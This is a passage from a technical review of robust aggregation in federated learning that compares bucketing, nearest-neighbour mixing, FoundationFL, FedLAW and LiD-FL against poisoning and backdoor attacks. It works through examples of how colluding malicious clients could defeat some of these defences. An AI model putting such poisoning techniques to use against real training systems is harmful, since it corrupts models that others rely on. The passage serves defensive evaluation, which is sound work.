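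An attack can be much more effective when the attacker knows the defence. Khan and colleagues designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the updates FLDetector predicts. When clients trained with FedAvg on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector detected none of the malicious clients, although it had previously detected them all.

An attack that researchers call adaptive may still be weak. If an attack that exploits knowledge of a defence does no more damage than one that doesn't, the researcher should look for a better attack before declaring the defence safe. The attack that Cao and colleagues designed for FLTrust did no better than an older one. Tusar and Sazid designed theirs to evade RepGuard, but it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary attack. They take this as a sign that imitating honest clients conflicts with planting a backdoor. It could equally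 mean that the attack was weak, and they acknowledge that stronger ones exist.

For a defence with reference data, the researcher should run the adaptive attack twice, once with an attacker that knows the exact reference examples and once with an attacker that has only similar data from the same source. If the defence works only against the second attacker, its security depends on keeping the examples secret. If the defence carries trust over between rounds, the attackers should also behave well at first to gain trust.

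### Reporting more than overall accuracy

Khan and colleagues show that overall accuracy can hide the damage from an attack. They removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% under the same attack with balanced data. But the average of the per-class accuracies was only 27%, because the model did well on the common class and poorly on the others. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual clients were below 66%.

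With a reference-based defence, the clients most at risk are honest ones that the server gives little or no weight. In a simulation, researchers know which clients are honest, so they can easily report the model's accuracy on those clients' data.

A backdoor's success rate should also be reported with the model's accuracy. On a third network dataset, Tusar and Sazid found that a backdoor succeeded 33% of the time under plain averaging and nearly always under the defences. They attribute the lower rate to a poor model rather than resistance to the attack.

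Random variation can be larger than the difference between two defences. In Tusar and Sazid's experiments with strongly skewed data, the backdoor's average success rate against RepGuard was 36% over the first three runs and 48% over six. The standard deviation between runs was 31 percentage points, so the average of six runs has a standard error of about 13 points. An operator comparing two defences should run both with the same divisions of the data and the same malicious clients, and compare the results run by run.

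## Choosing an aggregator that needs no reference data

An operator without suitable reference data has better options than a plain median or Krum. If malicious clients are a minority, the main difficulty is that honest updates differ from one another. Several newer methods therefore make the updates more alike before combining them, or learn how much weight to give each client. If malicious clients may be the majority, no rule can reliably pick the right model, as the example of the two camps showed. The server can instead keep several models and choose between them later.

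### Averaging updates before aggregating them

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Of the eight honest clients, four send 1 and four send −1, so their average is 0. The two malicious clients copy the second group, so the median of all ten updates is −1. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* calls this a mimic attack. The server can't filter out the copies because they are identical to honest updates.

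The remedy proposed there is bucketing, in which the server divides the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and applies an ordinary robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the median in the example is 0 in about 95% of rounds. In a test on non-IID MNIST data with 25 clients, five of them mimics, bucketing in pairs raised accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median and from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum. Plain averaging reached 92.7%, because copying an honest update does little harm to an average.

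Bucketing also helped when every client was honest but some classes were much rarer than others. It raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%, compared with 98.8% for plain averaging.

The drawback is that one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole group. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that pairing clients can lower the share of malicious clients a rule tolerates from a half to a quarter. If three of ten clients are malicious, they land in three different pairs in two thirds of rounds, and three of the five averages, a majority, are then corrupted.

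Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, propose nearest-neighbour mixing instead. For an assumed number $f$ of malicious clients, the server does the following:

1. It finds the $n - f$ updates closest to each update, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces each update with the average of those $n - f$ updates.
3. It applies a robust rule to the results.

In the example, $f$ is 2, so each average covers eight updates. The average is 0 for the clients that sent 1 and −0.5 for those that sent −1, so the median is −0.5. Mixing therefore does worse than bucketing against the mimics. But if the malicious clients send −100, the eight nearest neighbours of every honest update are the eight honest ones, so every honest client's average is 0 and the median is also 0.

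Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on strongly non-IID MNIST data with 17 clients, four of them malicious. The table gives the lowest accuracy under five attacks. Plain averaging without an attack reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
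| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing had the highest worst-case accuracy with every rule, although bucketing did slightly better with the geometric median under three of the five attacks. Even the best combination lost 19 percentage points of accuracy under its worst attack. The real loss could be larger, because each figure is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and a server without clean data can't tell when that point has come. González and colleagues use the same measure in ByzFL, a software library that includes both methods. An operator could use it to repeat such tests.

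The theory promises less than the experiment delivered. If a rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, meaning that its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the honest spread, then adding mixing gives a new constant

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1) .$$

This can be smaller than $\kappa$ only if fewer than a ninth of the clients are malicious, and in the test almost a quarter were. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) shows that mixing amounts to the server simulating one round of robust gossip between the clients, and uses this to design versions with tighter guarantees.

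### FoundationFL's synthetic updates

FoundationFL also tries to make the updates less varied, by adding copies of one that looks typical. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, define a round as follows:

1. The server receives $n$ updates and records the largest and the smallest value of every parameter. This gives two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$.
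2. It scores each update by its distance from the nearer extreme:

$$s_i = \min\left(\|g_i - g_{\max}\|,\ \|g_i - g_{\min}\|\right).$$

3. It selects the update with the highest score and makes $n/2$ copies of it. These are the "synthetic" updates.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to all $1.5n$ updates.

Each synthetic update is a copy of something a client sent, so it contains no new information. The method therefore works only if that client is honest or at least harmless.

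In the experiments, 20% of clients were malicious, and the trimmed mean was given the exact number. On CIFAR-10, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised its error from 0.25 to 0.79. FoundationFL's error under the same attack was 0.25, compared with 0.22 for plain averaging without an attack. A backdoor that succeeded 96% of the time against the trimmed mean succeeded 2% of the time against FoundationFL. FoundationFL also worked well on strongly non-IID MNIST data, where each client had only four of the ten digits. Its highest error under the untargeted attacks was 0.09 when combined with the trimmed mean and 0.11 when combined with the median, compared with 0.42 and 0.58 for the two rules alone.

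The server didn't need to know the exact number of malicious clients. When it discarded the 30 largest and 30 smallest values although only 10 or 20 of 100 clients were malicious, the error on MNIST never exceeded 0.07.

Fang and colleagues assume that most clients are honest, and their MNIST results show why the assumption is needed. The error stayed at or below 0.12 when 45% of clients were malicious. At 50%, the attack designed for Krum raised the error to 0.64 with the trimmed mean and 0.27 with the median.

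A short calculation suggests the true limit may be much lower. Suppose eight honest clients send 1 and two malicious ones send −9 and −4. The value −4 lies halfway between the extremes, −9 and 1, so it gets the highest score and the server copies it five times. The trimmed mean, discarding two values at each end, then returns −1.27 instead of the 1 it would return without FoundationFL. The median still returns 1, but if one of the eight honest clients turns malicious and also sends −4, FoundationFL's median becomes −4, while the plain median remains 1.

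The attack works the same way in a model with many parameters, and the attackers can make the error as large as they like. Krum counts only near neighbours to prevent this same trick. If the server copies a malicious update, honest values outnumber malicious ones only when

$$n - f > f + \frac{n}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad f < \frac{n}{4} .$$

The median version therefore tolerates a quarter of clients being malicious in the worst case, instead of a half.

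None of the twelve attacks in the paper was designed to control which update the server copies. The two that Fang and colleagues call adaptive come from a 2019 paper. In one of their tests, the server used the selected update alone, and the error on MNIST rose from 0.08 to 0.91 under both the Krum attack and a backdoor attack, so the server must sometimes have selected a malicious update. Attackers can also work out which update the server will copy, because the threat model lets them know the rule and every client's update. Fang and colleagues argue that attackers can't see the synthetic updates, but attackers don't need them to predict the selection.

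FoundationFL's convergence proof doesn't resolve the question, because it assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. FoundationFL was meant to work without such a dataset, so the proof covers a different method.

### Learning how much weight each client deserves

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedLAW, which trains the clients' weights along with the model. It chooses the model $\theta$ and weights $w_i$ to minimise the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$, where $f_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ of them may be above zero. To exclude $b$ malicious clients, the operator sets $s$ to $n - b$.

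Each round takes two exchanges with the clients:

1. The clients send their gradients $g_i$. The server combines them using the current weights and takes a trial step.
2. The clients send their loss $f_i$ and a new gradient at the trial model. The server combines the new gradients into $\tilde g$.
3. The server changes each weight by $\beta(\alpha \langle g_i, \tilde g\rangle - f_i)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes.
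4. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the cap and add up to 1, and uses them to combine the original gradients.

FedLAW gives a client more weight if its gradient agrees with the others and it reports a low loss. Parsa and colleagues tested it with 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On moderately skewed CIFAR-10 data with 40% of clients training on wrong labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy. The next best method, Bulyan, reached 62.2%; it shortlists updates with Krum and then combines them much like a median. With strong skew and reversed gradients, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. The comparison included bucketing but not nearest-neighbour mixing.

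This aggregator replaces clean data with a loss that each client reports for itself. Suppose a model has one parameter, $x = 2$, and the true loss is $x^2/2$. Three honest clients send the gradient 2 and a malicious one sends −2. With equal weights and $\alpha = 0.1$, the trial step moves the model to 1.9. The honest clients then report a loss of 1.805 and a gradient of 1.9, while the malicious client sends −2 again and claims a loss of 0. The bracket in step 3 is −1.62 for each honest client and −0.185 for the malicious one. If the server keeps three clients and caps each weight at a third, it drops an honest client. The combined gradient is 0.67, which is worse than the 1.0 from a plain average. If the malicious client had reported the true loss, the server would have dropped it instead.

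Parsa and colleagues say that a separate theorem covers attackers who falsify their losses as well as their gradients. But their experiments use five standard attacks, which corrupt labels or gradients or plant a backdoor. An operator should also test an attack that falsifies losses before relying on the method. A server with even a few clean examples could check whether a reported loss was plausible.

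The weights on CIFAR-10 also settled within about 20 rounds and hardly changed afterwards, so a client that behaves well until then might keep its weight when it starts to attack. The main theorem requires $2b + 2 \le n$ and a limit on the length of malicious gradients, which the server can enforce by clipping.

### LiD-FL's list of models

None of the methods so far is meant for a malicious majority. LiD-FL is. It draws on list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one is good. In the version by Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, the server keeps $q$ models and does the following in each round:

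1. It picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains that model on its own data.
2. It adds the result to the list, which now has $q + 1$ models, and sends the list to all clients.
3. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data. Malicious clients vote as they like.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

If a share $\gamma$ of clients is honest, the list length $q$ must be at least $1/\gamma$, rounded down. With 40% honest clients, two models are enough. When the server drops the model with the fewest votes out of three, that model has at most a third of the votes, so a model that all the honest clients support is kept. With 20% honest clients, the list needs five models.

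Training is slow because only one client contributes per round. The proof relies on progress only in rounds when the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least $\gamma/q$. This lower bound is one round in five when 60% of clients are malicious and one in 25 when 80% are.

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients and IID data. For a simple classifier on FEMNIST, its lowest accuracy under six attacks was 57% with 40% of clients malicious, 55% with 60% and 49% with 80%. With 60% malicious, the lowest accuracies of the median, the geometric median, norm bounding and plain averaging were all 2% or less, as expected of rules that need an honest majority. With 40% malicious, when most clients were still honest, the best of these four was norm bounding, at 24%. LiD-FL's results for a larger network look better, at 71% with 60% malicious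 and 58% with 80%, but three of the four comparison rules have identical figures at both levels, down to the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

These accuracies are for the best model on the final list, which Liu and colleagues identified using the clients' test data. In a real system, each client would choose a model for itself in the same way. LiD-FL therefore still needs each honest client to have some clean data, as UBAR does.

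An operator who wants to release a single model can't choose it by another vote, because the malicious clients have more votes than the honest ones. A few clean examples would usually be enough to choose. Ten would almost always distinguish a model with 71% accuracy from one with 5%, though they wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

The vote also depends on IID data. Suppose 40% of clients are honest, half of them children's hospitals and half general hospitals, and the list contains one model that works fairly well for both. Attackers add one model that is slightly better for children but useless for adults, and another that is slightly better for adults but useless for children. The honest votes split between these two, so the original model gets none and the server drops it. Liu and colleagues leave non-IID data to future work.

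### How the methods compare

None of these papers tests its method against FLTrust. Liu and colleagues discuss it but consider a clean server dataset unavailable when privacy matters. The closest comparison comes from separate experiments on the smartphone activity data, each with 20% malicious clients. Under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, FoundationFL's error was 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the rule, while FLTrust's was at most 0.05 in its developers' own test. The difference is small, and FLTrust used reference data drawn from the clients' data.

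Of these methods, bucketing works best with secure aggregation, because the server needs only each group's average, which ordinary secure aggregation can provide. Groups of two would offer little privacy, though, since a client colluding with the server could work out its partner's update from its own and the average.

Mixing needs the distances between individual updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) computes the mixed updates from secret shares and then runs Krum or a similar rule on shares of the result. *PRoVeFL* (2026) is a more general framework in which servers calculate sums, weighted averages and lengths from encrypted updates. FoundationFL is harder to run this way because it has to compare the clients' values for every parameter.

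LiD-FL offers the least privacy. Only one client trains in each round, so its update is not hidden in a sum with other clients' updates. The server then sends the new model to every client, and any of them can subtract the old model to recover the update.

| Method | Malicious share tolerated | Non-IID data | What the operator must know | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing in pairs | Up to a quarter in the worst case | Helps, but its worst case is poor | A bound on malicious clients | Yes, with larger groups for privacy |
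| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Below half | Best worst case in the 17-client test | A bound on malicious clients | With a special protocol |
| FoundationFL | 45% in tests, but two clients in ten can defeat the trimmed-mean version | Good in tests | A bound for the trimmed mean, an honest majority for the median | Difficult |
| FedLAW | 40% in tests, if clients report their losses truthfully | Good in tests | How many clients to keep, and a length limit | Untested |
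| LiD-FL | 80% in tests | Tested only on IID data | A lower bound on the honest share | No |
| FLTrust | About 40% to 60% under the attack designed for it | Good if the reference data match | Nothing about the clients, but needs clean, representative data | Through RFLPA, which needs mostly honest clients |

### Which systems each method suits

Bucketing is the natural choice for a system that runs on phones. A server that samples 1,000 phones can put them into 100 groups of ten, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the 100 averages. If 1% of the phones are malicious, they will typically spoil about ten groups at most. The server sees each honest update only as part of an average of ten, and the operator needs neither reference data nor a precise bound.

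A consortium of 20 hospitals with at most two malicious members would do better with nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Its members' data differ too much for a plain median, and comparing 20 updates with one another takes little time. Two in 20 is below the one-ninth limit, so both the theory and the experiments can support the choice. If the consortium has no central server, a clipping rule such as CS₊ serves a similar purpose.

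FedLAW could be worth its extra communication in a consortium with very skewed data, if someone can audit the losses members report. FoundationFL is harder to recommend, despite its excellent published results. An operator should test it against two colluding clients before using it, and prefer the median version.

In these systems, an operator loses little by giving up reference data. The operator loses much more when anyone can register, or when two compromised members would make up half of a consortium of four. Bucketing, mixing, FoundationFL and FedLAW all lose their guarantees in those cases. LiD-FL still works if the clients' data are alike and each client can choose its own model. If the data are non-IID, or the operator must release one model to everyone, none of the five methods can replace a trusted reference.
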